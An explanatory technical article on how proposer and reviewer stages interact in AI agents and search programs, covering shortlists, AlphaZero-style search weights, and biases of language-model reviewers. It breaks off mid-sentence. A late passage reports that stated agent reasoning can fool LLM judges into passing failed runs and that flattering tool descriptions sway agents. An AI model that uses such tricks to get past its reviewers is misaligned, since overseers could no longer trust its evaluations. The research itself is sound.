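Removing a shortlist is a direct way to find out whether it is limiting an agent's performance. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this on AWM, a web agent that normally uses MindAct's small model to filter the page. They found that the filter greatly reduced AWM's performance because it removed relevant elements along with irrelevant ones.

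| Mind2Web test | Correct elements, with filter | Without | Tasks solved, with filter | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, familiar websites | 50.6% | 78.3% | 4.8% | 15.3% |
| Unfamiliar websites | 41.4% | 74.7% | 2.3% | 6.2% |
| New domains | 36.4% | 74.8% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The two agents differed in more than the filter. Chae and colleagues ran the agent without the filter on GPT-3.5, but took the results with the filter from *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which used the stronger GPT-4. This should have favoured the filtered agent. With GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues' filtered agent picked 39.0% of elements correctly and solved 2.8% of the new tasks on familiar websites, so the gap is wider when the models match. Other differences between the two teams' set-ups may still explain part of the gap.

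Another result from Wang and colleagues supports the explanation. When they used the filter to shorten the pages stored in the agent's memory, the shortened pages contained no correct element 47% of the time. If the filter removed every correct element from the agent's current page equally often, even a perfect reviewer could pick a correct element at most 53% of the time. The filtered GPT-4 agent picked correctly 50.6% of the time, which would be close to that limit.

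Removing the shortlist had the opposite effect on the 220-million-parameter model described earlier, which did slightly worse with the whole page. A shortlist can therefore help a weak reviewer but limit a strong one, and its recall alone doesn't show which will happen.

### Why testing the halves separately misleads

Researchers often test a reviewer on lists that always contain a correct action. Chae and colleagues gave language models ten possible actions on a web page, one correct and nine wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly 53% of the time, and 73% when it could also see the page each action would lead to. This measures the reviewer's judgement well, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the nine wrong actions for the test. A working proposer makes different mistakes and sometimes offers no correct action.

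Combining separate test results for the proposer and the reviewer can also mispredict how often they succeed together. Suppose a reviewer chooses correctly on 80 of 100 steps when every list contains a correct action, and a proposer includes a correct action on 90 of those steps. Multiplying the two rates predicts 72 correct steps. The actual number could be anywhere from 70, if the proposer's ten misses all fall on steps the reviewer would have got right, to 80, if they all fall on steps the reviewer would have got wrong anyway.

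#### Weak proposers with a good reviewer

Hron and colleagues tested how proposers and a reviewer interact in systems with 2 to 20 proposers. Each proposer had its own share of the items and nominated one per round. The reviewer could use all the information about an item, while each proposer could use only a random part of it. The systems learned from the reward of the item the reviewer chose.

In tests built from Amazon product reviews, about a tenth of the options earned a reward. The two-stage systems did much better than a single program with the same limited information as a proposer, and they improved as the number of proposers grew. Most of the loss came from the proposers when there were few of them, and from the reviewer when there were many.

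The researchers give the example of a proposer that picks at random and finds a rewarded option only 10% of the time. Ten such proposers, each with different items, nominate at least one rewarded option with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Each proposer would look useless if tested alone, but a good reviewer could do well with their combined list.

#### Proposers that learn the wrong lesson

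Hron and colleagues also proved that separately trained proposers can leave the whole system doing no better than random recommendation, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses small constructed examples. In one, the first proposer has only item A, so it always nominates A. The second chooses between B and C and learns from the rewards of all three items.

| Item | True average reward | Features the second proposer sees | Its estimate |
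|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | (0, −1) | −0.375 |
| B | 0.50 | (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| C | 1.00 | (0, 1) | 0.375 |

The second proposer uses a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a learned number and adds the results. A and C have opposite features, so the model has to give them opposite estimates. The closest it can get to their true rewards is −0.375 for A and 0.375 for C, so it nominates B, even though C is the best item. Even a perfect reviewer then earns only 0.50 per round, while choosing at random among the three items would earn 0.58. More data wouldn't help, because these estimates are already the model's best fit.

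In this example, the problem disappears if the second proposer learns only from its own items, B and C. But Hron and colleagues give another example in which a proposer nominates the worst item if it learns only from its own items and the best if it learns from all items, so neither rule is always safe. Because the proof covers linear models and deliberately unfavourable divisions of the items, it shows that such failures are possible but not that they are common.

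The reviewer is easier to train separately. The researchers show that some learning methods limit the reviewer's loss no matter which candidates it receives. If the reviewer uses such a method and the proposers have no similar guarantee, the proposers' loss can make up most of the total loss in the long run.

#### Training the proposers together

The researchers' alternative is to train the proposers jointly and let the system learn which proposer should handle which items. They use a mixture of experts, a model that combines several predictors with learned weights. For each example with reward r, training tries to increase

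log Σₙ pₙ exp(−(r − r̂ₙ)² / 2σ²)

where r̂ₙ is proposer n's prediction, pₙ is the weight on that proposer for this user and item, and σ controls how quickly the score falls as the error grows. The sum is large when a proposer with a high weight predicts well. The others can be wrong about that item at little cost, so each can specialise.

On the Amazon data, with 10 or 20 proposers, joint training usually produced better recommendations than training the same model with items assigned to proposers at random. It sometimes did worse with only 100 training examples per item or with large item descriptions, probably because the model overfitted. Hron and colleagues had no access to a commercial system, so they couldn't test the method on live users.

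#### A deadlock between proposer and reviewer

A proposer that explores sensibly on its own can also fail once it has a reviewer. In *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (2020), Hron, Krauth and colleagues studied LinUCB, a rule that chooses the item with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus makes a program try unfamiliar items and learn from the results. The rule is close to optimal for a single program.

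Their example has three items with average rewards of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75. One proposer can propose only the first item, and the other can propose the second or third. The reviewer has already learned the true rewards.

1. The second proposer is uncertain about the 0.25 item, so it nominates that item in order to learn more.
2. The reviewer knows that the item is poor and chooses the 0.50 item instead.
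3. The second proposer gets no feedback on its nomination, so it remains uncertain and tends to nominate the same item again.

The system keeps earning 0.50 when it could earn 0.75. The formula at the start of this section assigns the whole loss of 0.25 to the proposers, because the reviewer always picks the better candidate. Yet the deadlock arises because the reviewer has information the proposer lacks. In simulations, training the reviewer more in advance made the system worse.

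The fix is to update the proposer whenever it is less certain about its nominee than the reviewer is, so that its estimate and certainty for that item match the reviewer's. With this change, a better-trained reviewer improved the results. Most agents built on language models don't learn while they work, so they avoid this deadlock. But developers who retrain a proposer only on executed actions have a similar problem, because the actions the reviewer rejected have no recorded outcomes.

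### Valid actions marked as wrong

Recall and selection accuracy both depend on a list of correct actions. Mind2Web's list comes from recordings of people completing each task. Deng and colleagues also accept page elements that have the same effect as the recorded one, such as the text inside a button. But they acknowledge that a task may have several valid solutions, and that the test can mark an agent wrong for following one that wasn't recorded.

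Suppose a recording of the failing-test example shows a programmer editing the function. The test would count reading the log as an error, even though reading the log has a higher value than the edit. If the proposer listed reading the log but not the edit, the test would record a miss by the proposer. If the proposer listed both and the reviewer chose reading the log, the test would record a mistake by the reviewer.

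This could change the diagnosis considerably. In the MindAct figures, the reviewer's loss with a list of 50 elements was 46.9 points. If a fifth of those supposed mistakes were valid alternatives, the true loss would be 37.5 points. The compounding calculation has the same limitation, because the 42% refers only to the recorded path.

Offline tests can also make an agent look better than it is. In Mind2Web, each step starts from the recorded history, so the agent never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes. Tests that run the whole task and check only the final result, such as terminal benchmarks, avoid both problems. But the final result doesn't show whether the proposer or the reviewer is weaker, so researchers have to replace one of them and run the tasks again to find out.

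## How does the proposer's weighting decide what the reviewer examines?

A hard shortlist turns the proposer's weights into a yes-or-no decision about whether the reviewer examines each action. In the failing-test example, a shortlist of the top two actions leaves out reading the log, so no reviewer can choose it.

Soft weighting keeps every action available. Some systems multiply the proposer's weight by the reviewer's score, and others use the weight to decide how much to search each action. A low weight can make the agent miss its best action in both kinds of system, but extra computation can make up for it only in the systems that search.

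### Multiplying the weight by a score

The kitchen robot SayCan is an early example of multiplication. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave it a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. A language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a valid next step for the user's instruction. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates the chance that the robot would complete the skill from its present position. The robot executes the skill with the highest product:

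P(right next step | instruction) × P(success | current state)

The rule assumes that a skill advances the task with the first probability if it is completed, and never if it fails. If the robot is in an empty part of the room, every "pick up" skill gets a low second factor, even if it sounds sensible. In Ahn and colleagues' tests on 101 kitchen tasks, the second factor nearly doubled the robot's performance.

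The same rule gives a poor result in the failing-test example, even if the reviewer scores every action at its true value.

| Action | Proposal weight | Reviewer's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| Edit the function | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.138 |
| Delete the test | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Read the log | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.024 |

The agent reruns the test. Reading the log has a twentieth of the weight of rerunning the test, so it would need 20 times the score to tie. That is impossible on a scale that ends at 1, so a more careful reviewer wouldn't help.

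Multiplication makes sense in SayCan because the language model receives no information about the room and the second model receives none about the instruction. In the failing-test example, the reviewer's score already covers everything that matters to success, so multiplying by the proposer's weight only adds the proposer's bias.

SayCan also computes both factors for every skill at every step, so its weights affect the choice of skill but don't reduce the amount of reviewing. When reviewing takes a lot of time or computation, a system can use the weights to choose where to focus it.

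### The search rule of AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The search runs one simulation at a time, following moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't seen. A neural network then estimates who is winning there and assigns a proposal weight to each legal move. The search includes the estimate in the running average for each move that led to that position.

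The proposer here is the part of the network that assigns the weights, and the reviewer is the search together with the value estimates. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, write the rule that picks each move in a simulation as the action a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

- Q(a) is the average value that the search has found for the action so far.
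- P(a) is the proposal weight.
- N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n(a) is the number that took this action.
- c is a constant that sets the strength of the second term.

The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely taken. An action's bonus grows slowly as the search takes other actions and shrinks each time the search takes that action. The bonus is proportional to P(a), so an action with a tenth of another's weight starts with a tenth of its bonus.

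### How long a rare action waits

Suppose a position has only two moves, and c = 1.5. The proposer's favourite is worth 0.6. The other move is better but has a small weight p, and the search values it at 0 until it has examined it. After N simulations, all of them spent on the favourite, the scores are

favourite: 0.6 + 1.5(1 − p)√N / (1 + N)

better move: 0 + 1.5p√N

The favourite's bonus soon becomes negligible. The search therefore turns to the better move roughly when 1.5p√N exceeds 0.6, or

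N ≈ (0.6 / 1.5p)² = (0.4 / p)²

A weight ten times smaller therefore makes the wait about 100 times longer. The figures in the middle column of the table are higher than this approximation because they include the favourite's bonus. For a weight of 0.1 the wait is 31 simulations instead of 16, but for the lower weights the difference is small.

| Weight of the better move | First examined after, c = 1.5 | First examined after, growing c |
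|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31 | 39 |
| 0.01 | about 1,800 | about 2,200 |
| 0.001 | about 162,000 | about 56,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 16 million | about 1.25 million |

The last column uses a more realistic c. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the formula for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans with a learned model of the game:

c = 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

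This c rises slowly with the number of simulations, which shortens the longest waits considerably. The inverse-square rule is exact only for a fixed c.

The wait also depends on the value that the search assigns to an unexamined move. The 0.6 in the formula is the gap between the favourite's value and this assigned value. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, starts an unexamined move a little below its estimate for the whole position. With a gap of 0.33, Leela's default reduction, the wait for a move with a weight of 0.01 falls from about 1,800 simulations to about 670. The example also assumes that the favourite's value stays at 0.6. If the search found a flaw in the favourite, it would examine the better move sooner.

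One examination may not be enough to show that a move is good. A chess sacrifice, for example, can appear to lose until the search has followed it for several moves. If the move with a weight of 0.01 appears worthless on its first nine examinations, its tenth comes after about 162,000 simulations, as late as the first examination of a move with a weight of 0.001.

These waits are short for a fast program. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). At that rate, 1,800 simulations would take about a fiftieth of a second and 162,000 about two seconds. If an agent needed one second per simulation because a language model had to predict and judge the result, 1,800 simulations would take half an hour for a single step.

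Independent sampling reaches rare actions sooner than the search does. An action with a weight of 0.001 has a 50% chance of appearing among 693 samples. The search uses most of its simulations to check the highest-weighted action more deeply, which is worthwhile if the proposer is usually right.

### Why the influence of the weights fades

Grill and colleagues found a simpler description of what the search rule does. Let y(a) be the share of simulations that goes to action a. The search approximately chooses the shares that maximise

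Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ Σ P(a) log(P(a) / y(a))

The first sum is the average value of the actions that the search takes. The second is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the shares equal the proposal weights. The search thus looks for high value but pays a penalty for departing from the proposer's preferences. With A available actions, the strength of the penalty is

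λ = c√N / (A + N)

which shrinks roughly as 1/√N once N is much larger than A. Quadrupling the simulations halves the penalty.

The solution gives each action a share equal to λP(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. The table shows these shares for the failing test, using c = 1.5 and the true values of all four actions.

| Simulations | λ | Rerun the test | Edit the function | Delete the test | Read the log |
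|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 45% | 28% | 5% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 21% | 14% | 2% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 7% | 5% | 1% | 87% |

Each action's share of the simulations stays fairly close to its proposal weight at first, then follows its value as simulations accumulate. In SayCan's product rule, the weight has the same influence however long the robot computes.

With few simulations, a real search does worse than the table because it has no value for reading the log until it examines that action. If reading the log starts at 0 and every examination returns an action's true value, the search first tries reading the log after about 175 simulations. AlphaZero-style programs normally play the action with the most simulations, and editing the function would already have about 110, so the agent wouldn't choose to read the log until after about 290 simulations in total.

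Grill and colleagues cite this delay as one reason such programs play poorly with few simulations. They modified MuZero to use the exact solution instead of the simulation counts, and compared this version with the original on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. Both versions did worse with five simulations per step than with 50, but the modified version was clearly better at five. From about 24 simulations upward, the two performed similarly. The researchers had tuned the settings for the original MuZero, so the comparison did not favour their own version.

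On a small budget, soft weighting behaves much like a hard shortlist. In the two-action example, a search of 16 simulations would never examine a move with a weight below about 0.15. The cutoff falls to about 0.05 with 100 simulations and about 0.004 with 10,000. A hard shortlist, however, in effect sets the weight of every excluded action to zero. The bonus c · P(a) · √N is then zero for any number of simulations, so the search never examines that action, whatever its value.

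### Evidence from Go and chess

The best-known case of a neglected move comes from the 2016 match between AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected 78th move. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's proposer had learned from human games, so it probably gave the move a similarly low weight. In the two-action example, the reviewer would not examine a move with that weight until about 16 million simulations had run. AlphaGo also had to foresee the move as a reply, and only some of its simulations would have reached the position where Lee could play it.

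The low weight can't be the whole explanation, however. Google gives the same odds for AlphaGo's own 37th move in the second game, which AlphaGo examined and chose. Once Lee had played his move, its weight no longer mattered, yet AlphaGo still misjudged the position. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis said the program's estimate of its winning chances was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only around move 87. Errors in the reviewer's value estimates are therefore part of the explanation too.

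In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) describe a chess position in which Leela had a forced checkmate in five moves but failed to find it after examining more than a million positions. Conventional chess programs, which search far more exhaustively, would typically find such a mate almost at once.

A low weight on the first move doesn't explain this failure either. The winning move had the second-highest weight, 16.5%, against 35.9% for the favourite, and Leela's value estimates for the two moves were nearly equal, at 63.5% and 64.5%. The search should therefore have examined the winning move early and often, so the obstacle probably lay later in the sequence of moves. Zhou and Riis blame the proposer for guiding the search badly, but they don't give its weights for the later moves.

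A low weight does more harm deep in a search, because each position there receives only part of the simulations. Suppose the mate depended on a later move with a weight of 0.001, and only 5% of simulations reached the position where that move was available. The search would try the move only after about 162,000 simulations had reached that position, which would take more than three million simulations in total.

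Search corrects the proposer quickly when only the first move is hard to find. In another of Zhou and Riis's positions, the proposer gave the winning queen sacrifice a weight of 16% and another move 61%, but Leela found the forced mate after examining 15 positions. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) likewise found failures in AlphaZero's weights and value estimates that the search hides.

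#### Solutions that the proposer discards

A proposer can give a low weight to a move even after computing that it wins. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the network that assigns Leela's weights. The network has 15 layers, and the researchers converted the intermediate result after each layer into a ranking of moves. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

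The network's internal look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. Its activations still represented later moves of the solution, and disrupting those activations lowered the correct move's probability. But the last layers favoured safe play. Although about 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, the network's final choice was a quiet move in 68% of the puzzles. When the researchers altered a late layer so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles.

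They then ran the full program, with search, on the same puzzles. The table shows how often it played the correct first move. The last column uses weights from the second-to-last layer, before most of the safety preference takes effect.

| Positions searched | Normal weights | Weights from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
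| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a budget of one position, the program plays the proposer's first choice. With 2,048 positions, search recovered almost every solution, so the proposer's error mainly delayed the solution. On puzzles that the proposer already solved, the normal weights did better. The weights from the earlier layer solved only 76.7% of those puzzles at the smallest budget, although they reached 98.6% with eight positions.

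The correct moves in these puzzles were unusually easy for the search to find. They had a median weight of about 16%, far above the weights that cause long delays before a move is examined. Sandmann and colleagues also kept only puzzles in which the network gave each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50%. In 97% of cases, the value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the network's choice. The search therefore only had to overcome the network's poor ranking of one move. The checkmate that Leela missed shows that searching a million positions may not be enough when the problem is something else.

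### When the weights protect the search

Spreading the search more evenly doesn't always help. MuZero learns its model of the game from its own experience, which includes few examples of the actions it rarely takes. He and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the real outcomes in two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and in the video game Breakout. The model's errors in predicting rewards were larger for sequences of actions that MuZero was less likely to take.

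The researchers then gave all actions equal proposal weights. With the learned model, the search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout, and did much worse in the pole task than the same search with a perfect model. In these tests they had also replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play in the model, so the results don't describe the complete program.

The proposal weights had therefore been keeping the search among actions the model could predict. A web agent that simulates its actions may have the same problem. If its world model is least accurate for unusual actions, examining more of them will give the reviewer more wrong predictions to choose from.

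### Actions that training never reinforces

AlphaZero-style programs use each search to train the proposer. The program records the share of simulations that each action received, and training moves the proposal weights towards those shares. When a search finds a good action that the proposer had underrated, training raises that action's weight, so later searches reach it sooner.

The same loop can keep the search from examining an action. With 100 simulations in the failing-test example, roughly 56 would go to editing the function, 41 to rerunning the test and three to deleting it. Reading the log would get none, because it gets its first only after about 175 simulations. The training target for its weight would then be zero, even though the search has found nothing wrong with it. If training lowered the weight from 0.03 to 0.01, the search would first examine this action after about 1,400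 simulations instead of about 175.

One weakness, which Grill and colleagues note, is that the training target improves only for actions that the search has taken at least once, and the search rule has no randomness that might lead it to the others. The search can still reach those actions later, because experience in similar positions can raise their weights, and programs usually add noise to the weights during training.

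In Leela's training games, the program scores every unexamined first move of a search as a certain win, so it tries each one at least once, however little weight the proposer gives it. Sandmann and colleagues ran this training search on the puzzles whose solutions the proposer had discarded, and on average 93% of the simulations went to the correct move. Training on those positions would therefore have corrected the proposer's weighting. The researchers conclude that such positions most likely never came up in training, and that the network favored safe moves, which works well in ordinary games.

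Examining every action helps only if the reviewer can recognise a good one. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, a game in which players take counters from heaps and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation identifies the winning moves, but it depends on whether certain counts are odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. On larger boards, the value estimates were no better than random guesses, so the search had no useful information to pass back to the proposer, and the proposal weights were also no better than chance.

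### Counting the weight only once

AlphaZero's rule needs a list of all legal actions. When there are too many to list, a program can sample some actions from the proposer and search among those. The weight could then count twice, because an action with a high weight is more likely to enter the sample and also gets a larger bonus in the search.

Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, correct for this in a program called Sampled MuZero. It draws K actions from a sampling distribution β. In the search rule, it replaces the proposal weight P(a) with a weight proportional to

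(β̂(a) / β(a)) · P(a)

where β̂(a) is the action's share of the K samples. If the program samples from the proposer itself, β equals P and the two cancel. The corrected weight is then simply the action's share of the samples.

Suppose the proposer is sampled eight times in the failing-test example, and it suggests rerunning the test in five samples, editing the function in two and reading the log in one.

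| Action | Original weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Edit the function | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Read the log | 0.03 | 0.125 |

Reading the log entered the sample by luck, and its original weight would limit how much it benefits. With c = 1.5, the search would examine the log after about 175 simulations under the original weights but after only 17 under the corrected ones. This advantage averages out over many samples, because the log is usually absent and then gets no simulations.

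The correction also works when actions are sampled at a higher temperature. Unlikely actions then enter the sample more often than their weights warrant, so the search rule gives them proportionately smaller bonuses. In each case, sampling and search together apply the weight only once.

Hubert and colleagues tested the program on Go, which has 362 possible moves, by having it sample 15, 25, 50 or 100 moves at a time. It played better with larger samples, and with 50 it came close to a version that considered every move. In Ms. Pac-Man, sampling two actions was too few for efficient learning, but sampling three worked nearly as well as considering all 18. Each result comes from a single training run. The tests measure average strength, so they don't show how often the program missed a rare but decisive move.

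Within one search, the program runs simulations only for the sampled actions, however long the search lasts. A new sample might include an omitted action the next time the program reaches the position.

The same choice about how often to count the weight arises when the reviewer examines sampled commands. Kang and colleagues' pairwise reviewer keeps one copy of each distinct command, so the weight affects which commands reach the reviewer but gives them no further advantage. WebOperator has an option that instead adds up the scores of equivalent actions, so the number of copies also affects the final score. If the copies have equal scores, this is SayCan's product rule with the number of copies in place of the weight.

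## How can a list of candidates mislead the reviewer even when it contains a good action?

The reviewer can choose a worse action even when the list contains a good one. The order of the candidates, and any scores or reasons attached to them, can affect a language model's choice even when they have no bearing on which action is best. The reviewer may also share the proposer's mistakes, or overrate a bad candidate by chance. Researchers have measured some of these effects on agents' actions and others only on judgements of text.

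### The order of the options

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested how order affects real tool calls. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, received a request and the descriptions of two tools, and had to call one of them. When the descriptions were identical, both models called the first tool roughly 86% of the time. The direction of the bias varies between models. In an exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the first of two similar tools in only 21% of trials.

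A preference between identical tools does no harm, and order made no difference to GPT-5.4-nano when one tool plainly didn't cover the region or language in the request. But the difference was harder to judge in trials where the unsuitable tool had a flattering description and a numeric limit too low for the task, and there GPT-5.4-nano called whichever tool came second 71 points more often. The order therefore often decided whether it chose a tool that could do the job.

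In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with lists of five interchangeable tools. They ran each request five times, with a different tool first each time. Across seven models, between 17% and 50% of a model's choices would have had to change for it to choose every position equally often. Position mattered most when the models had no strong preference for a particular tool.

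If a reviewer tends to prefer the first candidate, the harm depends on how the proposer orders its list. Independent samples arrive in random order, so the preference only makes the reviewer's choice more random. If the list runs from the highest proposal weight to the lowest, the preference favours the proposer's first choice every time. Kang and colleagues shuffle the candidates before passing them to their listwise reviewer.

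Long lists make the problem worse. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models between 5 and 160 options, exactly one of them correct, in text tasks such as choosing a medical diagnosis. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models had more trouble picking correct options near the end. The longer text explains only part of this. On one task, adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text never lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 160 options, comparing small groups first or combining answers from several shuffled lists raised accuracy by about 20 points. MindAct's groups of five page elements may therefore have reduced this difficulty for its larger model.

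### Visible scores and stated reasons

A system could show the reviewer each action's proposal weight, but the reviewer might then rely on it too heavily. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how earlier scores affect judgements of text. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from values below 4, the threshold for acceptance.

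The note lowered the average rating for seven of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell by 0.71 and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 and 14 percentage points. The note contained more than a score, so the score may not account for the whole effect. The effect on code reviews, the texts closest to a coding agent's work, averaged only 0.05.

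Visible ratings can also change which tools agents call. When Wang added star ratings to tool listings as a possible remedy for advertising, the share of trials in which agents called the heavily advertised tool fell by 13 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model.

Wang's main experiment tested praise that nobody could check, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of the calls by 43 or 44 points. Praise also led GPT-5.4-nano to call tools that couldn't do the job. Some tools had a numeric limit that was too low, such as a 5 MB maximum file size for a task involving a 300 MB file. The model chose such a tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language.

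A proposer's stated reasoning can also mislead the reviewer. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges passed web agents' failed runs up to 90% more often when the stated reasoning changed but the actions stayed the same. This is a reason to hide the proposer's reasoning from the reviewer, as Kang and colleagues and Bhandari and colleagues do.

### Near-duplicates that look like agreement

Eight samples from the failing-test proposer would include about five versions of rerunning the test. A reviewer could mistake these for five independent votes in favour, although one model produced them all from the same history. The repetition is good evidence that the action has a high proposal weight, but much weaker evidence that it will work. Kang and colleagues' pairwise system removes only exact duplicates, so two test commands that differ in one harmless option would both stay on the list.

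Apparent popularity can influence language models. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents evaluated songs, and some could see how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing the counts changed every model's choices, even though each agent saw the songs in a random order. The agents saw explicit counts and were choosing songs, so the result only suggests that repeated commands in a candidate list might sway a reviewer in the same way.

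Copies have another advantage that doesn't depend on influence. Each extra copy gives the action another chance at a lucky score. Suppose a reviewer scores each candidate separately, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. A proposal to rerun the test, worth 0.40, would outscore a proposal to edit the function, worth 0.55, about 14% of the time. If the list had five versions of the rerun and the errors were independent, at least one would outscore the edit 39% of the time.

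### Mistakes that the proposer and reviewer share

A model that misreads an error message when it proposes an action may misread it again when it reviews that action. If a proposer and a reviewer each misread the situation on 20% of steps, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on only 4% of steps. But if the reviewer is a copy of the proposer, both could be wrong on nearly 20%.

This may help explain why self-review barely changed Zou and colleagues' results on software tasks. Kang and colleagues compared their small reviewer's preferences with those of GPT-5.6 Sol on recorded steps to find out what the reviewer gets wrong. Before training, the reviewer ranked the same candidate first as Sol on 39% of steps, and training on Sol's judgements raised this to 58%. Another strong model looked for clear mistakes among the trained reviewer's remaining disagreements with Sol. In 67%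 of these, the reviewer had misjudged what a command would do or whether it could run. A proposer needs the same knowledge to suggest a good command, so a model that lacks it is likely to fail in both roles.

#### Agreement bias

Reviewers also tend to approve too much, which Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They showed models the actions and screenshots from about 1,300 complete agent runs on VisualWebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and asked them to judge each run. They then compared the models' verdicts with the benchmarks' own checks.

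Their remedy is to first show the model only the task and the opening screenshot, and have it describe what good behaviour would look like. The model then uses that description to judge the run. Because it writes the description before seeing what the agent did, it can't adjust the description to fit the agent's choices.

| Judge | Failed runs rejected, one step | Two steps | Successful runs approved, one step | Two steps |
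|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

With ordinary judging, GPT-4.1 Mini approved 60% of the failed runs. GPT-5 did much better, so models from late 2026 may have less of this bias. With the two-step method, every model tested got better at detecting failures, but most also rejected a few more successful runs, some of which had succeeded by luck. For example, an agent told to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind might buy the first search result, which happens to be the cheapest.

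The judges showed this bias even though they read no text by the agents, and models from other families had the same tendency, so it isn't just a preference for a model's own work. Using a different model as the reviewer is therefore not enough to remove it. Majority voting didn't help much either. For one judge on VisualWebArena, a single verdict detected 47% of failures and a majority vote detected 48%, because repeating the question tended to reproduce the same mistakes.

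Andrade and colleagues also used a judge to supervise agents during their runs. On VisualWebArena, an agent solved 45% of tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. The ordinary judge raised token use to 1.5 times that of the agent alone, and the two-step judge raised it to 2.2 times. On OSWorld, another agent solved 22%, 24% and 27% of tasks in the same three setups.

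This bias matters most for gates and correctors, which must decide whether an action is good enough. A ranker that overrates every candidate by the same amount still orders them correctly, but one that gives only yes-or-no verdicts and approves everything leaves all the candidates tied.

### Choosing the luckiest score

Even an unbiased reviewer tends to overrate the action it picks. Suppose eight candidates are equally good and the reviewer's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. It will pick the candidate with the most favourable error. The largest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.42, so the winning score overstates the action's value by about 0.14 on average.

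*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a more general formula for systems that test several changes and keep the best. If the errors average zero, then

average overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and h² is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences in value. κ is the average of the largest of K standard normal draws, where K is the number of candidates. κ is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen.

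In the example above, the candidates don't differ in true value, so h² is 0. Suppose their true values also have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then σ is 0.141 and h² is 0.5. The winner's score is on average 0.20 above the average candidate's, but only half of that lead is real, so choosing the highest score still improves the true value by about 0.10 on average.

The overstatement can make a fixed threshold too easy to reach. Suppose a corrector requests new proposals unless some candidate scores at least 0.6, and every candidate's true score is 0.5. With an error of 0.1, a single candidate reaches the threshold 16% of the time. The best of eight reaches it 75% of the time, so the corrector usually executes a candidate that it should have sent back.

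### When more candidates make the choice worse

Random errors reduce the benefit of having more candidates, but errors that consistently favour certain bad actions can turn the benefit into a loss. Suppose that half of a proposer's samples are good and score 0.7, 45% are bad and score 0.3, and the remaining 5% are bad but score 0.9 because the reviewer misunderstands them. The reviewer chooses correctly only if the list includes a good action and none of the misunderstood ones:

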